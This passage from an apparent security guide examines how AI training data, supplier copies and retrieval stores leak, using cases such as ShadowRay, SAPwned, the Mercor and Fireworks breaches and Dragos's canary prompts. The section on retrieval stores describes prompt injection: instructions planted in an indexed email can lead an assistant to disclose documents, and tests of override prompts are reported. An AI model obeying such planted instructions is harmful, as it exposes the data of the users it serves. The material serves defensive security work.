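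Many users had put their clusters on the open internet. Oligo found hundreds that intruders had already taken over, with traces going back to September 2023. MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets. ShadowRay is probably the 2024 attack that Hawkins and Thompson call the first known attack on an AI framework.

A cluster used for training or fine-tuning can usually read the datasets, on its own disks or in cloud storage. Oligo found credentials for production databases, cloud accounts and Hugging Face on the compromised machines. Intruders had also copied files of hashed passwords. But most of the clusters Oligo identified were running cryptocurrency miners or software that gave an intruder remote control, and Oligo does not document anyone copying a training dataset.

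*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers against the same weakness. Oligo had seen a few thousand Ray servers on the internet in 2024 and now counted more than 200,000. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. The article doesn't say how many, so the real growth may be much smaller. The attackers again mainly wanted computing power. One of the clusters they took over would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

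One compromised server had access to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the archive as everything the company had been doing for the past few years. They show that the intruders could reach it, but not that anyone took it.

These campaigns suggest that not every intruder wants training data. The attackers had access to datasets on many machines but mostly used the machines to make money directly. Valuing each dataset and finding a buyer is probably too much trouble for a criminal who breaks into thousands of servers at once. A rival or extortionist targeting one company would behave differently, and red teams usually imitate that kind of attacker. Even an attacker who takes over a server for its computing power can read the data on it, or sell access to someone who wants to.

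### What has changed in Ray

Ray 2.52, released in November 2025, added an optional login that requires a person or program to present a secret token before the cluster accepts a job. As of August 2026, users still had to turn it on themselves. The same version fixed another flaw, which let a malicious web page run commands on the computer of a developer who had Ray running. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, writes for Anyscale that on 17 August 2026 CISA added this flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave US federal civilian agencies three days to fix it.

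The default has been changing in stages since then. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for single-machine clusters, but if no token exists, some of them will still start without a login and only print a warning. Version 2.61 extends the login to all clusters. In that version, the main machine will not start without a token unless the user has switched the login off, according to Ray's development documentation.

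This removes the main cause of the two campaigns, but only for clusters that are upgraded. The login is also fairly crude, because every machine and user shares one token that never expires. The token keeps strangers out, but an intruder who finds it in an engineer's home directory can submit jobs just as the engineer can, and those jobs can read whatever the cluster can read. Saglam therefore recommends keeping the closed network as well as the token.

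### Platforms that several customers share

A company that rents an MLOps platform also depends on the isolation between its jobs and those of other customers. This isolation has to be strong because a training service lets every customer run any code they choose on the provider's machines.

The cloud security company Wiz tested SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models from the German software maker SAP. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the company's researchers signed up as an ordinary customer with basic permissions and started a training job. SAP had blocked the job from accessing most of the internal network, but its checks missed two settings that the researchers used to remove the restriction.

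Almost nothing inside the network required a login. Six shared file stores were open to anyone who could connect to them, and they held code and training datasets in folders labelled by customer number. A server that installs software on the cluster also accepted instructions from anyone, and the researchers used it to gain full control of the cluster. An attacker with that control could have read other customers' models and datasets directly. It also gave access to the credentials that customers had stored so that their jobs could fetch data from Amazon, Microsoft and other clouds. An attacker could have used these credentials to enter the customers' own accounts outside SAP's service.

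So an intruder could have obtained a company's training data without taking over any of its employees' accounts or machines. The company would have had little chance of noticing, since the break-in would have happened on SAP's network.

Wiz reported the flaws in January 2024. SAP released a first fix in February, Wiz bypassed it within two weeks, and SAP completed the repairs in May. Wiz says no customer data was compromised. It thinks the damage would have been minor if SAP's internal services had required a separate login instead of treating the internal network as trusted.

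Some designs do separate jobs well. JFrog compared two open-source tools that run finished models and found it easy to upload a model containing malicious code to both. In KServe, the code could not reach other models or datasets without another flaw in the underlying system. In Seldon Core, all models ran in the same container (a closed-off environment for running a program), so malicious code in one model could read and alter the others.

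A small mistake in the software that customers use can defeat good separation on the provider's side. In 2026 Unit 42 reported that Google's software development kit for Vertex AI gave storage buckets predictable names and did not check who owned them. An attacker with an unrelated Google account could therefore intercept a customer's model during upload and replace it with a malicious one, which would then run code on the machines that serve the customer's models. Google has fixed this flaw as well.

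### Counting who can reach Marlpit's corpus

In its list of data copies, Marlpit records two kinds of reader for the training corpus, data engineers and training jobs. To find the others, Marlpit's security manager draws an access graph. Each arrow means that the person or system on the left can read or control what is on the right.

```
2 data engineers     -> training corpus
2 administrators     -> training corpus
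cleaning script      -> training corpus
backup job           -> training corpus
4 ML engineers       -> notebook server -> training corpus
4 ML engineers       -> MLOps platform  -> training job -> training corpus
4 ML engineers       -> training code   -> training job -> training corpus
14 other developers  -> training code   -> training job -> training corpus
```

In the graph, 27 identities can reach the corpus. Of these, 22 are people and five are service accounts for the cleaning script, the backup job, the notebook server, the MLOps platform and the training job.

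The last line surprised the manager. The 14 other developers work on the website and the thermostats, and none of them has permission to open the bucket. But Marlpit keeps its training code in the same repository as everything else, every developer can change it, and the training job fetches the newest version every night. Any of the 14 could have the job copy the corpus somewhere else, and so could an intruder with one of their passwords. (The cleaning script's code is in a separate repository that only the two data engineers can change, or it would offer the same route.)

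The manager removes the 14 developers' permission to change the training code, and the count falls from 27 to 13. The developers hardly notice, because they never needed to edit that code. The bucket's own permissions have not changed, so a review of the bucket alone would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

The manager had first considered blocking the notebook server from reading the corpus. Without the other change, this would have lowered the count only from 27 to 26, because the four machine learning engineers could still have reached the corpus through a training job. It would also have left in place the copies they had already saved on the server.

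However, the count gives every identity equal weight, and some are much easier to take over than others. A break-in on the notebook server could expose the saved logins of all four engineers at once, so the manager has good reason to restrict the server too, even though that barely changes the count.

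## Data held by labelling contractors and hosted AI services

Marlpit's access graph covers only its own systems, but four suppliers also hold some of Marlpit's data: the helpdesk company, the labelling contractor, the monitoring supplier, and the AI company whose tuning service an engineer once tried. Removing permissions from Marlpit's developers does not protect those copies.

### What leaves, who can open it and how long it lasts

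A labelling contractor needs to know what a good answer looks like, so Marlpit sends a 12-page guide with worked examples along with the list of questions. One rule is that an answer must never suggest relighting a boiler if the customer has mentioned a smell of gas.

A tuning service receives the whole fine-tuning set because training runs on the service's machines. A hosted model receives prompts, which can contain much more than the user's question. If an assistant has a retrieval store, each prompt includes the passages it found there, so parts of internal documents leave the company with the prompts. Marlpit avoids this by running its assistant on its own machines, but its grading code sends the assistant's answers to the AI company for marking.

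Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. Logged prompts can therefore become labelling material.

Suppliers generally encrypt the data they store, but they also hold the keys, because an ordinary model can't work on encrypted text. This protects the data from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone who logs in as one of the supplier's employees. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an exception called "private inference", in which the customer encrypts each prompt for a protected machine and only the code running inside that machine can read it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying that code, which the customer can check before sending anything. OpenAI said in November 2026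 that it was testing this.

How long a copy lasts depends on the contract, and often on whether anybody remembers the copy.

| What Marlpit sent | When the copy goes |
|---|---|
| Labelling guide and batches of questions | The contract doesn't say |
| Fine-tuning set, uploaded for the trial | When someone at Marlpit thinks of deleting it, and later from backups |
| Answers sent for marking | At the end of the period in the AI company's terms |
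| Conversation logs | Some time after Marlpit cancels its subscription |

Some providers offer "zero data retention". According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), this means they do not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. The word "routinely" allows for exceptions. The setting also can't cover a fine-tuning file in the same way, since the provider has to keep the file at least until training ends.

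### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, and its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how the attack on Mercor began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner. This gave the group the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. In late March 2026, TeamPCP used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which sent the attackers passwords and keys from the machines that ran them.

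The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but developers download LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes. Many of the downloads in that window were probably of older, harmless versions. Even so, the volume helps explain how Mercor came to be, in its own words, "one of thousands of companies" affected.

Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, wrote on 2 April that Mercor had acknowledged a breach and had outside investigators at work, but did not answer specific questions about the claims of the extortion gang Lapsus$. The gang said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was not clear how the gang had got the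 data.

The Next Web breaks the four terabytes down, using court filings and the hackers' own claims:

- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a 211-gigabyte user database
- roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents

These sizes add up, which shows only that the claims are consistent with each other. None of the three items is a client's dataset, although the source code and database could well contain parts of one. Nolan says the reports of leaked client datasets are unconfirmed.

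Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, without giving a public reason. OpenAI said it was investigating but continued its current projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. On 1 April a woman in Hawaii filed a class action in California, arguing that Mercor relied on LiteLLM without monitoring it sufficiently. The suit concerns more than 40,000 people, whose names and Social Security numbers may be among the stolen data.

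### Why a rival might prefer the instructions

For those 40,000 people, the personal records are the worst part of the breach. Mercor's clients also worried about their training methods. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies may have leaked, and argues that methods are harder for a competitor to copy than datasets.

Marlpit's data shows why this could be true. Most of its 20,000 answers are about Marlpit's boilers, so they would be wrong for a rival's. The labelling guide would be much more useful to a rival. It covers which questions are worth labelling, which ones the engineers throw away, and when a second labeller has to check an answer. A rival could give the same rules to its own labellers and get answers about its own products. Those answers would also be hard to trace to the guide. Record companies could recognise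 their recordings in Suno's training data by their sound, but new answers written to a stolen guide need not share a sentence with the old ones.

A labelling guide is hard to keep secret because every labeller has to read it, and a rival could learn a good deal by hiring a few of them. Guides also go out of date as models improve and need help with harder questions. Information that labellers don't see is probably more valuable, such as which skills a company plans to train next and how it decides which answers to reject. Someone with access to the contractor's systems might be able to read this information for several competing clients at once.

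### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares what the company and its customers have said since. Fireworks first reported that the intruder had reached secrets, such as API keys, that some customers had stored for their evaluation jobs. At that point it had no evidence of access to models, datasets or training data.

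On 9 November, with Unit 42 now investigating, Fireworks said the intruder had also reached billing information and, for a limited number of customers, datasets and unfinished model weights.

By then there had been a second break-in. Attackers got into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on 24 October they used that access to run their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks' customers thus depended on a company that many of them had probably never heard of. OpenAI has had a similar but smaller problem with its supplier Mixpanel. Data exported from Mixpanel may have included the names and email addresses of people with accounts on OpenAI's developer site.

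Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals and resells access to language models, a practice known as "LLMjacking". Bot Mutiny's *Uber Says Its Drivers' Licenses Were Stolen From an AI Vendor* (2026) notes that this is Fireworks' own attribution. It is plausible because the practice can be lucrative. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google investigators who have seen such thieves run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. If Fireworks is right, the datasets were probably incidental to the theft, much as they were for the cryptocurrency miners on Ray clusters.

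Three customers have traced their own incidents to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks and put drivers' licence data in it. On 7 October an attacker read the data using Fireworks' valid credentials, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Uber learned of this from Fireworks two days later and cut the connection. Notices in three US states list about 7,870 affected people, but Uber has not given a total.

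An attack on users' machines began with a key that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, had given its supplier Fireworks. The key opened a bucket of traces (records of what Cursor's coding agents had done), some of which still contained credentials. Those credentials led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Cursor's marketplace served the tampered version to users for about 11 hours.

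Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks for tasks that included sorting its customers' AI chats by topic and purpose. When intruders accessed data at Fireworks, Notion had to rely on Fireworks to find out which of its data was involved. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks first told it, on 2 November, of a small set of accessed data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and on 4 November deleted everything it had at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all, and on 8 November it supplied the final dataset, which contained real chat transcripts.

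The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces, and most had no label identifying the author. The text of a chat can still reveal who wrote it, and Notion advised affected customers to change any password they had pasted into a chat.

Fireworks should not have been holding the Notion AI transcripts stolen in the attack on it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that Fireworks had promised in its contract to retain nothing, and quotes Notion's admission that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks' public privacy policy also contained zero-retention commitments, according to an August change record by ConductAtlas (2026).

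Yet *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks says it has found no sign of a leak from its inference service, where zero retention is the default. Both companies could be right if Notion's sorting jobs ran through another part of the platform. This is a guess, but it would fit with Fireworks's later suspension of batch processing and self-service dataset uploads and downloads.

### Exposure without a thief

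All these cases involved a deliberate effort to gain access, but data can also leak because a supplier leaves it open. In October 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents.

The 17.6 million figure counts files that strangers could have opened, whether or not anyone took them. The victim of a theft knows that somebody wanted the data, and often has some idea why, but after an exposure the harm may range from nothing to the loss of every file. Only the storage area's access logs can narrow it down. If the supplier never switched those logs on, its customers have to assume that every file was taken and change their passwords.

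A supplier can find an open bucket with a routine check of its own settings, without a red team. The misuse of valid credentials at Fireworks is harder to find in advance because the logins look normal.

### Two million prompts with bait in them

Customers can seldom tell whether a supplier has leaked their data. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, found a way to measure this from outside using canary records, which are fake records or credentials whose use reveals a leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team planted canary records in two million prompts and found three breached providers, other theft of prompts, and retention settings that had been ignored.

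The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a key to an empty AWS account, a password or a web link. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and that Moore controlled the systems the secrets led to. If anybody tried a secret, the team could look up which prompt it came from.

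*Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that none of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos got in touch. In the largest case, attackers captured every request from a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys that the Dragos team had sent. These requests were only about one in 10,000 of all the prompts, so a customer who tested that provider with one planted key a week would very likely have missed the theft.

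Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had refused before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as the provider received them. If so, a zero-retention setting could not have protected the keys, because it controls only what the provider stores afterwards.

Other leaks required no break-in. On an open marketplace for AI services, some sellers offered the lowest prices, then recorded and read the prompts they received. One person on a home internet connection in France manually entered passwords found in two prompts.

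A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained. In one case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had shown the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

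Because each secret is unique, the design identifies the leaked prompt almost beyond doubt, but it is less reliable at identifying the company responsible. A prompt may pass through a reseller, a router and a provider before it reaches a model, and any of them might have leaked it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. Hundreds of stolen keys from one provider within a few hours are strong evidence against that provider, but a single stolen key is not.

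The design is even weaker at identifying people. Secrets from two of the breached providers turned up on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker was behind both breaches, but the server alone doesn't identify that attacker because anyone can rent one.

The experiment also misses anyone who reads a prompt without trying the secrets planted in it. A rival who wanted Marlpit's questions and answers would have no reason to try an AWS key found among them. Dragos's three breaches are therefore a minimum, and they mostly involve thieves looking for credentials. The team planted its secrets in prompts, not in uploaded datasets, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often fine-tuning files are stolen.

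OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models). It had not named the removed providers by 1 December, and they may not be the three that Dragos found. OpenRouter says it is adapting the method for continuous testing.

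### What a red team can do about a supplier

An organisation can authorise a red team to attack only the systems it controls. That excludes a supplier's machines, which usually hold other customers' data as well. The route that Wiz found at SAP, for example, led directly to other customers' files. Breaking in without the supplier's permission would probably be a crime, and a supplier with 10,000 customers could hardly let each of them attack it at any time.

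A right to test is also hard to negotiate. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, end users of AI may lack the contractual leverage and technical visibility to check on their suppliers. Marlpit, for example, would get the standard terms.

Some contract terms are still worth asking for, such as a deadline for deletion, a list of subcontractors, prompt notice of any breach and a summary of the supplier's own security tests. A contract helps a customer to claim damages, but it doesn't ensure that the supplier deletes the data. Fireworks had promised Notion zero retention, and Notion had no way to see that Fireworks was breaking that promise.

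A joint exercise can test how the two companies respond to a breach, which a contract can't. The labelling contractor might report at an agreed time that a labeller's account has been stolen, and the companies would then time how long Marlpit needs to find out which questions that account could open. Notion waited six days after the first notice from Fireworks for the final dataset. A willing supplier might also set up a separate account with invented data for the red team to attack.

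The third option, a simulated supplier compromise, needs little or no help from the supplier. The organisation creates an account with the same permissions as the supplier's, gives it to the red team and monitors what the team does. Everything the team accesses belongs to the organisation. Such an exercise might have exposed the weaknesses at Uber and Cursor, but not those at Notion or among Mercor's clients.

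| Customer | Where the data was | What the customer could have tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | In a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks | Whether an alert goes off when somebody misuses the supplier's login |
| Cursor | In a bucket that a key issued by Cursor could open | What the key opens, and whether the traces contain credentials |
| Notion | At Fireworks | Very little, apart from planting canary records |
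| Mercor's clients | At Mercor, if the attackers took it | Very little, apart from planting canary records |

Marlpit tries this with its labelling contractor. The two companies exchange questions and answers in batches of 500 through a folder in Marlpit's cloud account. The red team, given the contractor's access, finds all 40 batches still in the folder and can read and change all 20,000 questions and answers. Marlpit's import script rereads the whole folder each time it runs, so an altered answer in an old batch would go into the next fine-tuning set. No alarm goes off, because the contractor's account is supposed to read and write there.

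The security manager has the engineers move each batch out of the folder once they accept it, so a stolen contractor login now exposes 500 questions at a time. The contractor's machines still hold whatever its labellers have saved over the years, and Marlpit can only ask the contractor what that includes.

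## Document stores that models consult when answering

Anyone who can ask an assistant a question can read some of its retrieval store. Hawkins and Thompson call the data that companies connect to AI this way "crown jewel data". Companies tend to connect a lot of it, because an assistant can answer more questions when it has more documents to search.

Marlpit is about to do the same. The company has a support assistant and now wants another for its staff. The new one would search 400,000 documents, nearly everything on the shared drive, including contracts, installers' reports and personnel files.

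### How retrieval works

Indexing software first splits each document into passages of a few paragraphs, because a language model can take only a limited amount of text with each question and because one embedding is a poor summary of a long document. An 80-page boiler manual might give 160 passages. A smaller model then computes an embedding for each passage, usually with several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The software saves the embedding in a vector database with the passage itself and labels such as the document's name and who may read it. It also builds an index, which lets the database find similar embeddings without comparing the question with every passage.

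When an employee asks something, the assistant computes an embedding of the question and looks for the passages with the most similar embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)
```

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the passage. The dot product q · d is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The lengths |q| and |d| are each the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in that embedding. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score should mean that the question and passage are closer in meaning.

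Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. A question about a boiler that keeps cutting out is (3, 4), a repair note about faulty ignition is (4, 3), and a page about the thermostat's wifi is (12, −5). The repair note scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the wifi page scores (36 − 20) / (5 × 13) = 0.25, so the assistant picks the repair note. It adds the best few passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them.

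The formula does not depend on who is asking. If an apprentice asks what Marlpit's installers earn, the best match is probably the payroll file. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026), who work at the software company Red Hat, call this the gap between relevance and authorization. They put 300 documents from three invented departments into one system and had users from each department ask about the others' documents. Without a permission check, 98 to 100% of these questions returned at least one passage that the user had no right to read. Ordinary use would produce fewer leaks, because every question in the test was about another department's documents. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested assistants that keep information from earlier conversations. When the search ignored permissions, 82% of the 100,000 contexts (the text that the model receives with a question) contained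 something forbidden.

### An employee's account, the indexing account and the store

An intruder can get at Marlpit's documents in three places, and they differ a good deal in how much they expose.

| What the intruder takes over | Documents within reach | How the intruder reads them |
|---|---|---|
| A typical employee's account | 20,000 | A few passages per question, through the assistant |
| The service account that copies documents into the index | 400,000 | Whole files, directly from the shared drive |
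| The vector database | 375,000 | Passages in bulk, with their embeddings and labels |

If the assistant checks permissions correctly, a stolen employee account exposes only what that employee could already open, but the assistant saves the intruder a lot of searching. CISA's red team had to go through hundreds of home directories to find a password, whereas an intruder at Marlpit could ask where the file server's password is. Copying all 20,000 documents through the assistant would take thousands of questions, which somebody ought to notice.

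The indexing account has to read every document that anybody might ask about, so stealing it exposes 400,000 documents, 20 times the 20,000 exposed by stealing a typical employee's account. The assistant's permission check doesn't prevent this, because the intruder reads the files directly from the drive. Even 20 stolen employee accounts would usually expose less, since many of their documents overlap. The indexing account also reads huge numbers of files every night, so a theft could be hard to distinguish from routine indexing.

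The vector database holds slightly fewer documents than the drive. The indexing software skips 30,000 photographs and drawings without any text, but the database still has 5,000 documents that staff have since deleted from the drive. An intruder can read the original text directly because it is stored beside the embeddings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that even without that text, an attacker can turn embeddings back into most of what they represent, so anyone who can read the database can in effect read the documents.

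The assistant's service account can search the whole database because the assistant has to answer everybody. Arceo and Narsing warn that AI agents often fetch data with their own credentials instead of the user's. In that case, an apprentice can read the payroll file through the assistant unless the developers have written in a check that prevents it.

### Why permissions drift

That check depends on permissions the indexing software copied from the shared drive, where someone may have set them years ago. In October 2025, NVIDIA's red team listed insecure permissions on retrieval data among its three most significant findings from assessing dozens of AI applications. The team commonly sees permissions go wrong in three ways.

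Sometimes the permissions were already wrong at the source. Suppose that a Marlpit manager once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company just to send it to one colleague. For years this did no harm, because nobody else had the link. The new assistant would quote the spreadsheet to anyone at the company who asked about pay. This is usually called oversharing, and no permission check can stop it, because the file's settings allow everyone at the company to read it.

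In other cases, the indexing software doesn't reproduce the source's permissions. NVIDIA often traces this to an indexing credential with overly broad read access. The software can open every file, so nothing fails if it doesn't record who else may open them.

Permissions can also be lost when documents are split into passages. The drive attaches permissions to documents, but the search returns passages, so every passage needs its own copy of the document's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing labels in *Protection Is Not One Event*. Their filter blocked forbidden documents as long as the labels were complete. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled text as open to everyone, the model again copied protected text word for word in 9.4 to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled text as closed would have prevented this, but it would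 also have hidden some documents from people entitled to them. Employees complain about missing documents but seldom about having too much access, so developers are under more pressure to leave unlabelled text open.

The third cause is delay. Marlpit's indexing software runs at 2 a.m. If a manager makes a file private at 9 a.m., the assistant can keep quoting it for another 17 hours. It may do so for longer in a conversation where it has already retrieved the file, because systems often keep earlier text without checking permissions again, as Arceo and Narsing note.

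Deletion can take even longer. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) examined three widely used vector stores (ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate) after a tenth of their records were deleted. The deleted embeddings no longer appeared in searches but were still in the index files on disk, where, according to Liu and colleagues, they stay until somebody rebuilds the index. An intruder can exploit this only with access to those files, so it adds to the damage from a compromised store but not from a compromised employee account.

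NVIDIA doesn't say what share of documents drift affects, and outsiders can't easily find out because they would need to know who was supposed to read each document. A company can measure part of it by comparing a random sample of documents in the store with the originals. If Marlpit checked 200 documents and found 9 with more readers in the store than on the drive, the rate would be 4.5%, or about 17,000 of its 375,000 documents. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 9,000 to 31,000. The comparison would also miss the salary spreadsheet, because it has the same wrong permissions in both places.

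### Filtering after the search

A system can check permissions after the search, before it, or by giving each group of users an index of its own.

The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source program for managing permissions, describes checking permissions after the search as the most common approach. The database returns the most relevant passages from the whole store, the assistant checks whether the user may read the document each passage came from, and only the permitted passages go to the model. This works with any vector database and can use current permissions.

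The main drawback is that the search may not return the passages the employee is permitted to read. At Marlpit, a typical employee can read 5% of the documents. If the search returns 25 passages, and permission is unrelated to relevance, an average of 1.25 will pass the check, and none will pass in about 28% of cases (0.95²⁵). The real figures should be better, because employees mostly ask about their own work. The assistant could also fetch more passages, but it would need about 100 to end up with five, and would have to check each one.

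Arceo and Narsing measured how filtering passages by permission after the search gets worse as a store grows. Their system fetched five times as many passages as it needed, then removed those the user was not allowed to read. In a store of 100 passages, it found everything relevant that the user could read. At 1,000 passages it found a tenth, and at 50,000 only 0.2%. Nothing leaked, but the assistant was nearly useless. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found no such loss, because its tests included only eight distracting items and the search returned 20. Small trials can therefore make filtering after the search look better than it will be in a large company.

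Studies disagree somewhat about whether filtering after the search is also less safe. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, conclude that late checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite a study in which searching first and checking later exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. Yet neither Arceo and Narsing nor *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found that any forbidden text got past a late check. The studies probably count different things. A search that ignores permissions will fetch forbidden passages, and these may end up in a log or a cache even if the check keeps them from the model.

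Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, show that ordinary databases that filter results after running a query can reveal hidden records through side effects, such as how long the query takes. To exploit this, an attacker needs fairly direct access to the database's search functions, which a chat window may not give.

### Filtering before the search, and separate indexes

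When the filter comes first, the database considers only passages whose labels match the user, so all the results are usable, however large the store. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, checking permissions added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the model took seconds to write an answer. Some vector databases cannot filter during the search, so a company may have to change its database.

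This method also relies entirely on the copied labels, which drift as described above. NHIMG, a website about the security of program identities, recommends late filtering because a check against the source uses current permissions. The argument is sound, but a company can combine the two methods by filtering by label first and then checking the few remaining passages against the source. The second check adds little work because it covers perhaps five passages instead of a hundred. It catches permissions withdrawn since the last indexing run, but it can't bring back a document that the old labels wrongly hid.

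Giving each group of users a separate index prevents a faulty filter from returning another group's documents. SC Media mentions a case in which one corporate client's confidential information appeared in answers to another because the two shared a vector database. Separate indexes suit corporate clients well because two companies seldom have documents in common.

Departments within a company need to share documents. If each of Marlpit's 12 departments had its own store, a safety notice for all of them would need 12 copies, and each copy would have to be deleted separately. Arceo and Narsing note that if each group also gets its own models and tools, costs rise with the number of groups, however little each group uses them. Separation can also make answers worse. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, keeping each session's material apart lowered by 23 percentage points the share of relevant,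 permitted items that the search found, compared with a shared store that checked permissions first.

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) proposes a compromise that groups documents the same people may read and copies some of them between groups, up to a fixed storage budget. But it leaves open how to update the groups when someone loses a permission, which is when drift between the groups and current permissions causes harm.

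Separate indexes also add little protection against a break-in if the same key opens all of them. An intruder with that key, or with access to the indexing account, can bypass the separation as easily as they could bypass a filter.

A mixture makes sense for Marlpit. The security manager leaves the personnel files out of the index, filters everything else by label before the search, and has the assistant check the final passages against the drive. Of these measures, only leaving out the files helps if someone steals the vector database. It also helps if someone steals the indexing account, provided Marlpit has removed that account's permission to read the files.

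### Leaving the decision to the model

Some developers skip these checks and instruct the model not to reveal confidential information. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that this doesn't work because a prompt can't enforce the rule it states. Once the payroll file is in the prompt, only the model's behaviour keeps it out of the answer.

Newer models can apply access rules quite well if they know when to. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested AI agents on office tasks in which some information needed permission. The agents often read this information too early because they didn't recognise that they needed permission first. With a checklist of what to verify, every model got between 97.2 and 100% of these tasks right. A checklist is worth having where the rules are too vague for labels. But an intruder can ask hundreds of questions, and even with a failure rate of 2.8% would soon obtain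 some restricted information.

Checking the finished answer is not a substitute either. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that removed any run of eight words copied from a protected source. It completely stopped longer word-for-word copying, but the model still revealed facts in its own words. An attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three, with each follow-up adapted to the previous answers. Most published tests would have missed this increase, since only 11 of the 118 papers in the survey let the attacker adapt several questions to the system's replies.

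Text inside the store can also cause a leak. A model doesn't reliably distinguish information from instructions in the text it retrieves. If an outsider can get a document into the store, for example by sending an email that the assistant indexes, instructions in it may lead the assistant to disclose other material. NVIDIA often finds that too many people can add to a retrieval store, and considers this hard to fix because users want the assistant to summarise incoming email. It suggests keeping external email in a separate source, or letting users choose whether to search only their own organisation's documents.

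Permission checks limit the damage from such instructions but don't prevent it. Arceo and Narsing tried 90 prompts that attempted to persuade the system to ignore its rules. Without a permission check, 62 to 80% of them retrieved another department's data, and with one, none did. The user was the attacker in those tests, but when the instructions are in a document, the user is the victim. The assistant is allowed to read everything the victim can read, so the check won't stop it from retrieving any of those 20,000 documents for the attacker.

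Permissions also apply to one document at a time, while a model can combine several. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model may infer something sensitive from fragments that are harmless separately. At Marlpit, one document might list the addresses due for a boiler service, and another might list the customers who have postponed theirs because they are away. An employee allowed to read both could already compare them by hand, but the assistant can do it in a single answer.

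### Vector databases on the open internet

These checks don't matter if strangers can connect to the database directly. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) searched the internet for servers running Chroma, a popular open-source vector database. It found 1,170, of which 406 returned data without a login. The rest refused access or were empty. According to Chroma's documentation, the login was off by default, much as it was in Ray.

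Most of the 406 open servers held little of interest. UpGuard thinks people were mainly trying out the software, and a typical server with real content described the amenities of flats and hotels. But one held personal information about people in Canva Creators, a programme run by the design company Canva, and another contained customer support chats. An open server may also let strangers change its contents.

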